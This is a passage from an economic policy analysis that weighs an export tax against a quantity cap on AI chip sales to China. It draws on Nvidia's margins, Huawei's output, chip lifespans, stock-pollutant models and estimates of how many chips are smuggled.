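| 4.8 million | 6.3 | Multiply it by 79 |

On the central estimate, a cap is better only if doubling China's compute would make the harm at least twenty times as large. By the earlier calculation, a doubling would move China ahead by a little over three months and let it run twice as many copies of its AI. Someone who expects self-improving AI to give a decisive advantage to whoever develops it first might well believe that three months could matter that much. If change is expected to be gradual, it is easier to defend the assumption that harm rises with about the 1.5th power of compute, which favours the tax by a wide margin.

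These thresholds also depend on how quickly the value of a chip falls as exports rise, which is the other line in the diagram. If that value fell by $1,000 instead of $2,000 with every further 100,000 exports, the power needed in the middle row would drop from 4.3 to about 2.7, and doubling China's compute would only have to multiply the harm by about six.

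## Evidence on what is lost when a chip is not sold

The United States' gain from exporting a chip is mostly the seller's profit. Supporters of exports say that sales also help indirectly, by paying for American research and keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology. When chips are in short supply, the amount a domestic buyer would have paid for the same chip must be subtracted from the total.

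Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so production costs were about a quarter of its revenue. At that margin, a chip that sells for $30,000 earns about $22,400 more than it costs to make. The first chip in the running example, worth $30,000 after production costs, would sell for about $40,000.

### What sellers have lost

In that same quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This was about 2 percent of its revenue. In 2022, Chinese orders made up more than 20 percent of its sales, according to Bloomfield and Gordon's *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (2026). The 2 percent understates what Nvidia would sell under free trade, because both sides limit sales.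 Two million H200s a year at $30,000 each would bring in $60 billion, or about 13 percent of annual revenue at the latest quarterly rate.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, measured what investors thought such losses were worth. It tracked American suppliers' share prices when the US government put one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list, covering 250 of these events between 2010 and 2022 and 156 suppliers. Within 20 days, the shares were 2.5 percent below the level predicted, from each company's earlier share price movements, for a case without the news. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the whole group lost about $130 billion.

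They also compared the suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but had no listed customers. After a customer was listed, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent relative to these companies, but their capital spending did not fall significantly. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not make up for the lost customers at home or in allied countries.

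The $130 billion is investors' estimate of total lost future profits, not an annual loss. It covers many industries, and the data end just after the first AI chip controls. Bloomfield and Gordon put the figure above $150 billion and attribute it to controls on chips, but the study's 2025 revision supports neither claim.

Some of the loss came from customers the government had not restricted. Suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships in China. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared these customers would resell goods to listed companies. A ban on sales to one buyer can therefore reduce exporters' sales to other buyers too.

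ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models a complete break in which American companies lose all their chip sales to China, from AI processors to sensors. ITIF is a Washington think tank with technology companies among its donors, and it recommends keeping controls to a minimum. The report estimates an initial loss of $77 billion in annual sales and $14 billion in research spending. The model can't be used to estimate the slope of the value line, because it assumes that research is always 17.7 percent of revenue, so each dollar of lost sales cuts research by the same amount however many sales have already been lost.

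### Whether the sales pay for research

Research spending can't simply be added to profit, because companies pay for it out of the same revenue. The value line should instead include the benefit that extra research brings to the rest of the country.

ITIF's 17.7 percent is also too high for Nvidia, whose total operating expenses, including research, were $9.2 billion in the October quarter, or 8 percent of revenue. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter, so it doesn't need another $2.4 billion of Chinese sales to pay for its research.

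Bloomfield and Gordon focus on companies' incentive to invest in research, rather than the cash they have for it. They cite economic evidence that productive companies invest more in invention when they can sell to a larger market, and think it natural that companies would invest less when their market shrinks. They propose pairing stricter controls with tax credits for research in the affected industries. If the credits kept research from falling, lost research would no longer be a reason to export chips, though the government would have to pay for the credits.

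CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no decline in research. It classified the 30 companies in a leading index of semiconductor shares as affected or unaffected based on their earnings calls, and compared the two years before each set of controls with the two years after. Companies affected by the October 2022 controls raised research spending by 68 percent, while unaffected companies raised it by 27 percent.

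That doesn't show the controls were harmless. The affected companies were the ones selling AI hardware at the start of an AI boom, and they might have spent even more without the controls. CSIS itself offers the boom as an explanation. The 2019 restrictions on Huawei are a better test because they came before the boom. Both groups then raised research spending by about 30 percent.

If a $30,000 chip sale pays for $2,400 of research, and the rest of the country gains another $2,400 from that research, the chip's value rises by about a tenth, which hardly changes the slope. The $2,400 research figure is generous given Nvidia's rate of spending.

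### When the factories are full

A chip sold to China may be one an American customer can't buy. Nvidia's finance chief expected supply to remain a bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist*. Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* reported in August 2026 that Nvidia was also warning of memory shortages.

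Suppose American buyers would take any number of the same chips at $20,000 above production cost. Exporting a chip then gains only the difference between its value abroad and its value at home, so the value line in the running example drops by $20,000, from 30 − 2q to 10 − 2q, with the same slope.

Full factories lower the value line and probably also steepen it, because exporting more chips means turning away American buyers who would pay more. If the value lost at home rises by $1,000 with every 100,000 chips exported, the line becomes 10 − 3q, though the American market is so large that the true increase is probably smaller. A steeper line favours a tax. But there may be no exports worth allowing, and so nothing to tax, because the flat-harm line starts at $15,000 and the first exported chip is now worth only $10,000.

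When factories are at full capacity, some demand shocks also have no effect on exports under a tax. If an AI boom raises the value of a chip by $4,000 in both countries, the seller has no reason to move chips from one to the other.

CSIS's *Export Controls*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, argues that making H200s does not take capacity from newer chips. Nvidia's latest design, Vera Rubin, uses a more advanced TSMC process than the H200 and different packaging and memory, so Howell sees no practical way to shift production between them. This argument is reasonable for Vera Rubin but weaker for Blackwell, the generation in between, which uses the same family of TSMC processes as the H200. All three also need high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make.

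The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong already exist, so sending them to the mainland would use no factory capacity. The cost of sending them is what another buyer would pay for them.

### How buyers respond to price

Nobody appears to have measured how strongly Chinese buyers respond to the price of AI chips, but Nvidia's margin of 74.8 percent gives a rough indication. If a seller can make as many chips as it likes and sets the most profitable price, dividing 1 by its margin gives the percentage by which sales would fall if the price rose by 1 percent. For Nvidia's margin, the fall is about 1.3 percent.

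When factories are full, the cost of selling a chip includes what another customer would have paid for it. This lowers the seller's margin, and a lower margin implies that buyers respond more strongly to price. If selling a $30,000 chip to China means giving up $20,000 elsewhere, the margin is a third, which implies that a 1 percent price increase would reduce purchases by 3 percent.

For a single seller facing straight-line demand, the response gives the slope:

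**Fall in marginal value with each further chip = 2 × price / (response × chips sold)**

The table applies this to a price of $30,000 and gives the fall per 100,000 chips. The last row might describe buyers who have a good alternative.

| Fall in sales when the price rises by 1 percent | If China buys 500,000 chips | If China buys 2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 percent | $9,200 | $2,300 |
| 3 percent | $4,000 | $1,000 |
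| 6 percent | $2,000 | $500 |

The size of the market matters as much as how strongly buyers respond to price. When many buyers want chips at about the same price, supplying another 100,000 hardly lowers the price.

Prices in China provide a second, cruder estimate. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that the asking price of an eight-chip H200 server tripled in the year to October 2026, to more than 6 million yuan. That is about $115,000 per chip, up from $38,000, including the rest of the server. EconoTimes reported a lower price from a Chinese university's procurement notice, which listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $67,000.

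Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about two million H200s for 2026. Suppose they would have bought that many at $38,000 each, and that a supply of only about 100,000 pushed the price to between $67,000 and $115,000. Then with every further 100,000 chips, the price falls by $1,500 to $4,000, and the amount a single seller earns from selling one more chip falls by $3,000 to $8,000. These estimates are probably too high, because demand for computing grew during the year, which would have raised prices anyway, and unofficial sellers charge for the risk they take.

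Buyers can also switch to another American product. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that meets the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion, or about $12,000 a card. If a buyer who can't afford a taxed H200 buys several of these instead, Nvidia keeps some of the profit and China gets some of the compute. A tax on the H200 alone could therefore reduce H200 sales sharply but reduce China's total compute much less.

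### Huawei's chips as a substitute

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, was rated at about four-fifths of the H200's speed in 16-bit arithmetic and about two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. According to AsiaOne, the H200 is especially useful for training when buyers use it with Nvidia's software.

In June 2025, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, but other estimates were about 800,000. Exports of 500,000 H200s would have been two and a half times Huawei's output by the first estimate and less than two-thirds of it by the second.

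Huawei still produces far less compute than Nvidia. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to release two more AI chips in the first and third quarters of 2027. Peddie (2026) writes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the training version is coming three quarters early, but Huawei admits it can't make enough chips to meet demand.

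As in the earlier example, a close substitute flattens demand for American chips and makes a tax riskier if the harm line stays the same. But if the substitute is Chinese, the harm line changes too, because an exported chip that replaces a Chinese one adds nothing to the rival's compute.

Suppose a share r of exported chips replaces equivalent Chinese ones, because Chinese makers produce less when imports push prices down. If the value and harm lines are straight, this multiplies the slope of the value line by 1 − r and the slope of the harm line by (1 − r)². The factor applies twice to the harm slope because each export adds less compute and so also moves China less far along the harm line.

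In the steep-harm example, value falls by $2,000 and harm rises by $4,000 with every 100,000 chips, so a cap is better than a tax. If half of the exports replace Chinese chips, both slopes become $1,000 and the tax and cap work equally well. If more than half do, the tax is better. The harm from the first chip also falls by the same proportion as the compute it adds, so the government should allow more exports.

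At present, Chinese chips probably replace almost none of the chips that are not sold to China, because Huawei can sell every chip it makes regardless. Replacement would become important if Chinese production caught up with demand.

### Whether restrictions speed up self-sufficiency

ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* argues that letting American companies compete in China denies Chinese chipmakers the scale they need to compete globally, though it accepts that China won't remain dependent forever. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that restrictions have made China's push for self-sufficiency more urgent and better coordinated.

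Earlier restrictions provide some evidence for this. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 American rule on exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. They compared the goods it covered with goods it narrowly left out. Chinese companies affected by the rule raised research spending by 49.1 percent and patenting by 41.3 percent. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the restricted lists formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and that the listed companies' suppliers outside the United States earned more.

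The usual reply is that Beijing would pursue self-sufficiency anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, one aim of the controls was to slow China's existing efforts to build its own chip industry. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* notes that the $47.5 billion chip fund China announced in May 2024 was its third round of state-led investment in a decade. The first round dates from 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls.

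Beijing's behaviour in 2026 is stronger evidence for the reply, because a government that wanted to remain a customer would not have restricted purchases as Beijing did. When Washington began to allow H200 sales in January, Chinese customs officials told agents that the chips were "not permitted" to enter, according to Howell. By July, officials had reportedly told some companies they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese chips for running models.

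Restrictions could still have accelerated the effort by giving private companies a reason to join it. But more research and patents don't necessarily mean more AI chips, because Chinese output also depends on manufacturing equipment that the United States and its allies restrict separately. Selling H200s takes little business from Huawei while Huawei can't fill its own orders. Those sales might take more later, so dependence is a better argument for a long-term policy of exporting than for any one year's sales. If Beijing is reacting to the threat of being cut off rather than to the number of chips it receives, dependence adds little to the slope of the value line.

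### How large the surprises are

Chinese companies reportedly ordered two million H200s for 2026, but few reached the mainland. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 each. At $30,000 a chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales would amount to about 80,000 chips. Nvidia had left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for that quarter, and after stopping shipments it left them out of the next quarter's forecast too.

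Beijing's import limits caused much of the gap between orders and deliveries, so most of that gap doesn't measure a demand shock. Buyers who expect to receive only part of an order also have a reason to ask for more than they need. Server prices tripled, which suggests that what buyers will pay per chip can change by tens of thousands of dollars within a year, although scarcity explains some of the increase.

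Even a $10,000 shock would be two and a half times the one in the running example. Exports under the tax would swing between zero and a million chips, and the choice between a tax and a cap would matter about six times as much. The tax would be $1.25 billion better than the cap under flat harm and $2.5 billion worse under steep harm.

### A range for the slope

Marginal value plausibly falls by $1,000 to $4,000 with every additional 100,000 chips (the middle row of the table), though the drop could be as small as $500 or as large as $9,000. It would be somewhat larger if factories were full and smaller if a Chinese substitute were plentiful.

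If harm grows with about the 1.5th power of China's compute, as in the earlier rough calculation, marginal harm rises by only about $300 per 100,000 chips, so a tax is better even at the lowest of these figures. A cap would be better only if harm grew faster than the 2.7th power of compute at the bottom of the $1,000 to $4,000 range, or the 7.6th power at the top. At the 7.6th power, doubling China's compute would multiply the harm by almost 200.

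The weakest part of this estimate is how Chinese buyers respond to price. The 3 percent figure comes from assumptions about Nvidia's costs, not from their actual purchases, and the available prices are mostly asking prices in a market with very few legal sales. If Beijing let its companies import freely, a year of sales at different prices would provide much better evidence.

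## Chips that last for years and rules that can be revised

An export rule controls how many chips China receives each year (the flow), but the harm depends on how many it has in use (the stock). A chip sold in 2026 may still be training models in 2029, so if a tax lets through more chips than officials intended in one year, the extra chips can stay in use for years afterward. Economists have studied this problem for pollutants that build up, above all carbon dioxide, and most have concluded that a tax is better than a cap, though their reasons apply only partly to chips.

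### How a one-year surplus adds up

Now let d be the amount by which a year's marginal harm rises with each additional chip in use. A share ρ of the chips wears out or becomes useless every year, and the government gives harm a year from now β times the weight of the same harm today. If strong demand leads the rival to buy x more chips under a tax than under a cap, (1 − ρ)x of them are left after a year and (1 − ρ)²x after two.

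In Weitzman's formula, a swing of x chips adds dx²/2 to expected harm. Because that cost depends on the square of the surplus, it shrinks by (1 − ρ)² each year as the chips wear out, and discounting shrinks it further by β. Adding up all the years gives the same total as a single year with a steeper harm line, whose slope is

**D = d / (1 − β(1 − ρ)²)**

The seller's profit still comes all at once, so b is unchanged, and the tax is better only if b is larger than D. Newell and Pizer (1998) derived this result in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, with extra terms for growth and for lasting shocks.

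Suppose the $1,000 slope in the flat-harm example is a yearly figure, β is 0.95 and a quarter of the chips drop out each year. The slope to use in the comparison is then about $2,150. That is just above the $2,000 by which value falls, so the tax goes from being $200 million better than the cap to $30 million worse.

| Chips lost each year | Slope that counts, flat harm | Tax's advantage, flat harm | Tax's advantage, steep harm |
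|---|---|---|---|
| 9 percent | $4,690 | −$540 million | −$3.4 billion |
| 25 percent | $2,150 | −$30 million | −$1.3 billion |
| 50 percent | $1,310 | $140 million | −$650 million |
| All of them | $1,000 | $200 million | −$400 million |

The discount rate matters less here than how long the chips last. If the government discounted next year's harm by 20 percent instead of 5, the tax's advantage in the second row would be about $36 million.

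Estimates of how long chips last cover most of the range in the table. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a Meta study with a 9 percent annual failure rate. It also cites an analyst who thinks chips lose 85 to 90 percent of their market value within three to four years, or 38 to 54 percent a year. SpaceDaily reports that Nvidia defends a working life of four to six years. The blogger Goedecke cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia first made in 2020.

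Resale prices probably exaggerate how fast a chip stops being dangerous. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an old chip becomes uneconomical once its electricity and cooling cost more than the market pays for its output. An army that can't buy newer chips might keep running it anyway.

The adjustment applies only to harm counted a year at a time, not to the $20,000 at which value and harm cross, which is a lifetime figure. At the middle rate, a chip does about 3.5 times as much discounted harm over its life as in its first year, while the slope rises only 2.15 times. The slope rises less because the surplus shrinks as it ages, leaving fewer chips that each do less additional harm. On ChinaTalk's central estimate of China's compute, and if China's stock otherwise stays the same size, harm must grow with the 4.3rd power of compute to justify a cap before allowing for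 wear, and with about the 6.3rd power after. Durability therefore strengthens the case for a cap only if the yearly slope is already known to be steep.

### Why carbon favours a tax

Carbon dioxide lasts far longer than any chip, so its multiplier is much larger, about 25 on Newell and Pizer's figures. They still found that a tax on carbon gained $520 million more than a quantity limit in a single year. The two would be equal only if marginal damage rose 7,300 times as steeply as they estimated, or 360 times as steeply for a policy fixed for forty years.

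This is because the carbon that people had added to the atmosphere was about 34 times a year's emissions. One year's emissions barely changed the total, so the last ton of the year did almost the same damage as the first. Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant*, reached the same conclusion with other estimates. They would have had to change key figures by a factor of more than 1,000 to make a limit better.

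The chips added in a year can be large relative to the existing stock. Two million H200s would add about 70 percent to China's compute, so the existing stock would be only 1.4 times the year's additions. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the worldwide stock tripled in 2025, so that year's additions were twice the stock at the start of the year.

Newell and Pizer also found that, for most accumulating harms, a tax is better whenever the best policy cuts the flow by less than about 40 percent. This rule excludes cases where the stock is less than 20 times the yearly flow or harm soon outgrows the cost of preventing it. It doesn't cover chips, because their stock is far below 20 times the yearly flow and, in the running example, the best policy cuts exports by two-thirds. Officials therefore can't rely on the usual argument from climate policy to choose between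 a tax and a cap, and have to estimate the slopes.

Durability matters less when computing grows fast. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new world AI capacity was doubling every nine months. If harm depends only on the ratio of the two sides' compute, and both sides' compute doubles every year, a surplus of 200,000 chips soon becomes a small part of the total. The multiplier at the middle rate of wear is then only 1.15, and the tax keeps about $170 million of its advantage under flat harm.

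In the models so far, the size of the existing stock doesn't directly affect the choice between a tax and a limit. In *Taxes and quotas for a stock pollutant with multiplicative uncertainty*, Hoel and Karp (2001) assumed that officials were unsure of the slope of the value line instead of its height, and found that a larger stock then favours a limit. This effect reversed the choice only when they assumed that doubling atmospheric carbon would reduce world output by 30 percent.

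### Correcting the rule every year

The calculations above assume that officials set a path for the tax or cap and never change it. In their first paper, Hoel and Karp also let officials reset the tax each year after seeing how large the stock has become. If a tax lets in too many chips one year, officials can raise it the next.

Assume the chip figures above and harm that starts the year after a sale. If the path is fixed, a cap is better than a tax under their formulas once harm rises more than 0.49 times as fast as value falls. Yearly revision raises that threshold to 0.77. The ratio is 0.5 in the flat-harm example, so a fixed tax does $8 million worse than the cap, while a tax revised every year does about $120 million better. Under steep harm, revision cuts the tax's disadvantage from $1.2 billion to about $510 million.

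The correction is only partial, because selling fewer chips also costs money. After a surplus of 200,000 chips under flat harm, 150,000 of them would still be working a year later, but the best response would cut that year's exports by only about 60,000. Hoel and Karp found that as the time between revisions shrinks, the tax always becomes the better choice, but its advantage over the cap also shrinks towards zero.

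Revising the rules doesn't remove chips that have already been delivered. In the earlier example of a crash programme, the tax let through 800,000 too many chips. About 600,000 of them would still be working a year later, so even a complete ban would come too late. Yearly revision works well for moderate surpluses when harm rises smoothly with the number of chips, but poorly near a threshold.

A tax also lets officials see how many chips buyers want at the taxed price. Under a cap, they can gauge demand only if companies can trade licences, because the licence price then shows what another chip is worth.

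Governments also revise rules for reasons that have little to do with new information, and Washington dropped its 2025 ban on the H20 chip within months. Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, studied permits that companies can move between years, so today's permit price reflects the rules companies expect later. In their climate example, such permits beat a tax by $2 billion over five years. But if politics drives some of the revisions, companies also respond to changes that reflect no new information, and a tax can do better.

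### When strong demand lasts

Hoel and Karp assumed that each year's demand shock disappears before the next year. Parsons and Taschini (2011), in *Stocks & Shocks*, argue that the usual case for a carbon tax depends on that assumption. They consider a country that must keep its total emissions over several years below a fixed amount. If cutting emissions is unusually expensive for one year only, the country should emit more that year and less later, and a steady tax achieves this. If the cost has risen for good, there is no cheaper year to wait for, so the country should keep to the same emissions path and let the price rise, as happens under a cap.

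A surge in demand for chips might last one year if a buyer is filling a new data centre, or be permanent if a discovery makes every chip more useful. If half of each shock carried over to the next year and nobody revised the tax, surpluses would accumulate. By Newell and Pizer's formula, the tax would eventually do about $550 million a year worse than the cap under flat harm.

Revising the rules only partly solves this. *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* (Karp and Traeger 2018) shows that a lasting shock moves the harm line as well as the value line. If chips become more valuable for years, officials will allow more exports throughout that time, and China's stock will grow larger. A chip sold today then does more harm because it adds to a larger stock. The same link between demand and harm weakened the case for a tax earlier, but here it arises without any military build-up.

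With yearly revision, their formula makes the cap better in the flat-harm example when more than about 43 percent of a demand shock lasts into the following year. The 2026 jump in Chinese server prices built up over a year, and most of its possible causes, such as better algorithms or growing use of AI, would not disappear in the next, though scarcity might. Shocks to chip demand therefore probably last long enough to matter, which leaves the tax and the cap close to even in the flat-harm case.

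### Buying ahead of a rule

Buyers who expect a stricter rule have a reason to buy early. Suppose Chinese companies expect a ban next year, and this makes a chip worth $10,000 more to them now. Under a fixed tax in the running example, exports rise by 500,000 chips, and 375,000 of those extra chips are still working a year after the ban takes effect. A cap already in place would have prevented the increase.

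China's purchases before the United States tightened its export controls in 2023 show that a gap in a rule can have the same result. The October 2022 controls covered chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia made versions with slower data links, the A800 and H800, and sold them legally in China. By August 2023, Chinese internet companies had reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including roughly 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. Washington banned both models that October, before the chips ordered for 2024 could ship.

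It is unclear how many of those orders were stockpiling, because the boom after ChatGPT would have raised demand anyway. But the chips remained useful. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024, more than a year after sales of that chip became illegal.

Short notice limits early buying. In 2023 the US government told Nvidia to apply the new export rule at once instead of after the planned 30 days, while the AI Diffusion Rule left four months between its release and its main compliance date. Depreciation also discourages stockpiling, since chips stored for later use lose some of their value every year. If buyers expect a rule to loosen, they may put off purchases, so a government that starts with strict rules avoids a rush to buy.

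### Whether to start strict or loose

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. Society can adopt it in some sectors of the economy before others. If disaster strikes, some of the sectors that adopted it can't stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so the best plan is to start with few sectors and speed up adoption later.

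In their illustration, the technology initially has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After ten years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 13 percent. Full adoption takes around 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

The same logic applies to a single chip. Suppose it is worth $20,000 to the exporting side and will do $7,000 of harm over its life if the rival's AI proves manageable, or $70,000 if it proves dangerous. Officials put the chance of danger at 20 percent. Selling now gains $400 on average. If officials will know the answer in a year, they can wait and sell only if the AI proves manageable, which gains about $9,900 on average after discounting.

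Waiting is worth this much only if officials learn something in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology, though they acknowledge that early adoption may speed up learning. American officials can learn a good deal about what AI makes possible from models built at home, without exports. They would learn less about what China's armed forces do with their chips, and a few years without visible harm are weak evidence of safety if a rival would hide its best weapons until a war.

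Starting with loose rules makes more sense if the danger is several years away. At a 25 percent yearly loss, fewer than a quarter of the chips sold today would still be working in five years. When a threshold is distant, Newell and Pizer suggest a tax now and a limit later, because decay and discounting shrink the effect of today's surplus. But the models and skills that a rival gains from chips don't wear out at the same rate, and expecting a limit encourages buyers to stockpile.

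Acemoglu and Lensman's model has no rival who can build a substitute while society waits. In the one-chip example, suppose refusing the sale might lead a Chinese company to make an equivalent chip it would not otherwise have made. If it does, the exporting side loses the sale and suffers the harm anyway. Waiting is worse than selling now if the chance of this is more than about one-third. If the Chinese chip would have appeared regardless, waiting risks only the sale and is still better than selling now unless the chance of losing the buyer is above 96 percent.

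Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, so delaying exports by a year would probably lead to few additional Chinese chips. Refusing exports for years is riskier, because it gives Chinese companies time to build factories that would keep producing chips after Washington allowed exports again.

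## Smuggling and rented computing power

The examples so far assume that China uses exactly the chips Washington allows it to buy, but actual use can be lower or higher. Washington had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese companies by November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026), but few of them had reached the mainland. Meanwhile, Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips and rented many more in data centres abroad. The harm depends on all the compute they use, including smuggled and rented chips.

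### What a smuggler can earn

A smuggler earns what a restricted buyer will pay for a chip, minus the chip's price elsewhere and the cost and risk of moving it.

In the running example, a dominant seller facing no restrictions would charge Chinese buyers $15,000 above production cost. Suppose it charges the same everywhere else. A cap of 500,000 chips raises the Chinese price to $25,000 above cost, creating a $10,000 gap between the price in China and the price elsewhere. A $20,000 tax also leads to 500,000 exports, so it creates the same gap. If sellers competed and absorbed none of the tax, the gap would equal the tax, and a cap that allowed the same number of exports would create the same gap.

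People who say that taxes cause less smuggling than caps are often comparing a loose tax with a tight cap. A $10,000 tax would let through a million chips and shrink the gap to $5,000. The 25 percent charge in the earlier example would let through about 1.4 million and leave a gap of less than $1,000. Either would leave smugglers little to gain, but so would a cap set at the same number of chips.

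A tax has an advantage over a cap if officials would hand out licences badly. Suppose officials give one of four equal buyers no licences and divide its share among the others. The excluded company would pay up to $30,000 above production cost for its first chip, which is $15,000 more than the price elsewhere. Under a tax, any company that pays can buy. A cap works equally well if companies can resell their licences. The American allowance of up to 100,000 H200s per buyer could create more such gaps between what companies would pay for a chip if deliveries ever reached it, because some companies want far more chips than others.

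The gap also responds differently to demand shocks under the two policies. Under the cap, it is $14,000 when demand is strong and $6,000 when demand is weak, compared with $12,000 and $8,000 under the tax. The average is the same, but smugglers have more to gain under the cap when Chinese demand for chips is strong.

### How many chips were smuggled

The most widely quoted estimate is that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper by Grunewald and Fist (2025) for the think tank CNAS. Grunewald and Fist used news reports to estimate how many sellers were in the Chinese grey market and how many chips each might sell in a year, then extrapolated. The 140,000 figure is their model's median estimate, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

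They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stocks sellers claimed to hold implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, although Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. The trade seems to have grown quickly, since CNAS (2023) guessed that only hundreds of chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would reach China in 2023.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of the compute inside the country. The paper's estimate for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure.

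Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate smuggling. The first added up alleged cases of diversion, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by their likely sales, as CNAS had done, and gave about 700,000.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's second method uses some inputs from CNAS, and ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents also started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI's first method is more independent, but two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. The method also depends on a guess that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the smuggling. Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10 to 80 percent, a range that alone could change the estimate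 eightfold.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos and colleagues found at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. Some mismatches don't indicate smuggling, because China records where a server was made and other countries record where they shipped it. The category also includes ordinary servers, but the servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests AI hardware. If the whole $11 billion went on eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, it would have bought about 220,000 chips.

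Nanos and colleagues' total of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips is harder to compare. It would be about 1.2 million chips at the power use that Sastry and colleagues give for a cluster of H100s. That is well above Epoch AI's central estimate, but the total also covers most of another year.

The prices of smuggled chips give some indication of how hard smuggling is. In 2024, according to reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, smuggled chips cost little more in China than legal ones did in the United States, and arrived within weeks. Such a small premium under a ban suggests that smuggling was cheap and that competition among sellers kept prices down. It probably doesn't reflect weak demand. Epoch AI puts later resale prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times what server makers charged, and Chinese quotes for H200 servers then tripled in the year to October 2026. Smuggling may have become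 harder, demand may have grown, or both.

In the largest smuggling case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find at its data centres. Rhodium Group reports that the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in November 2026. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court.

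If the authorities catch one smuggled chip in four and the price gap is $10,000 per chip, the penalty must exceed $40,000 per chip to make smuggling unprofitable on average. Grunewald and Fist found that the Bureau of Industry and Security had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. They estimated that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were more than double the Bureau's annual enforcement budget.

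### How leakage changes the slope rule

The main advantage of a cap is certainty about how many chips the rival will get, and smuggling reduces that certainty. When demand is strong, a cap creates a larger gap between chip prices in the rival's market and elsewhere, so smugglers bring in more chips.

If sellers compete, a tax keeps the price gap fixed, so smuggling stays steady. The cap then loses a small part of its advantage. Suppose smugglers supply a quarter of the extra chips that the tax would have let through. The swings under the cap are a quarter as large as under the tax, and they add a sixteenth as much expected harm, because that harm depends on the square of the swing. In the earlier example with competing sellers, this would cut the cap's advantage under flat harm from $800 million to $750 million.

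Smuggling can strengthen the case for a cap when one seller dominates the market. When demand is strong, the seller raises its price as well as selling more, so the price gap that encourages smuggling widens under a tax as it does under a cap. Under the tax, the extra smuggled chips add to a rise in legal sales, which a cap would prevent.

Let κ be the share of any unexpected increase in demand, measured at the old price, that smugglers meet under a cap. Assume that smuggling rises in proportion to the gap and that prices outside China stay the same. A shock of u then changes the rival's total supply by 2κu/b under the cap and by (1 + κ)u/b under the tax. Smugglers also undercut the seller, which reduces the tax's gain from flexible legal sales by a share κ. Putting these together gives

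**Expected advantage of the tax over the cap = (1 − κ)s²[b − d(1 + 3κ)] / 2b²**

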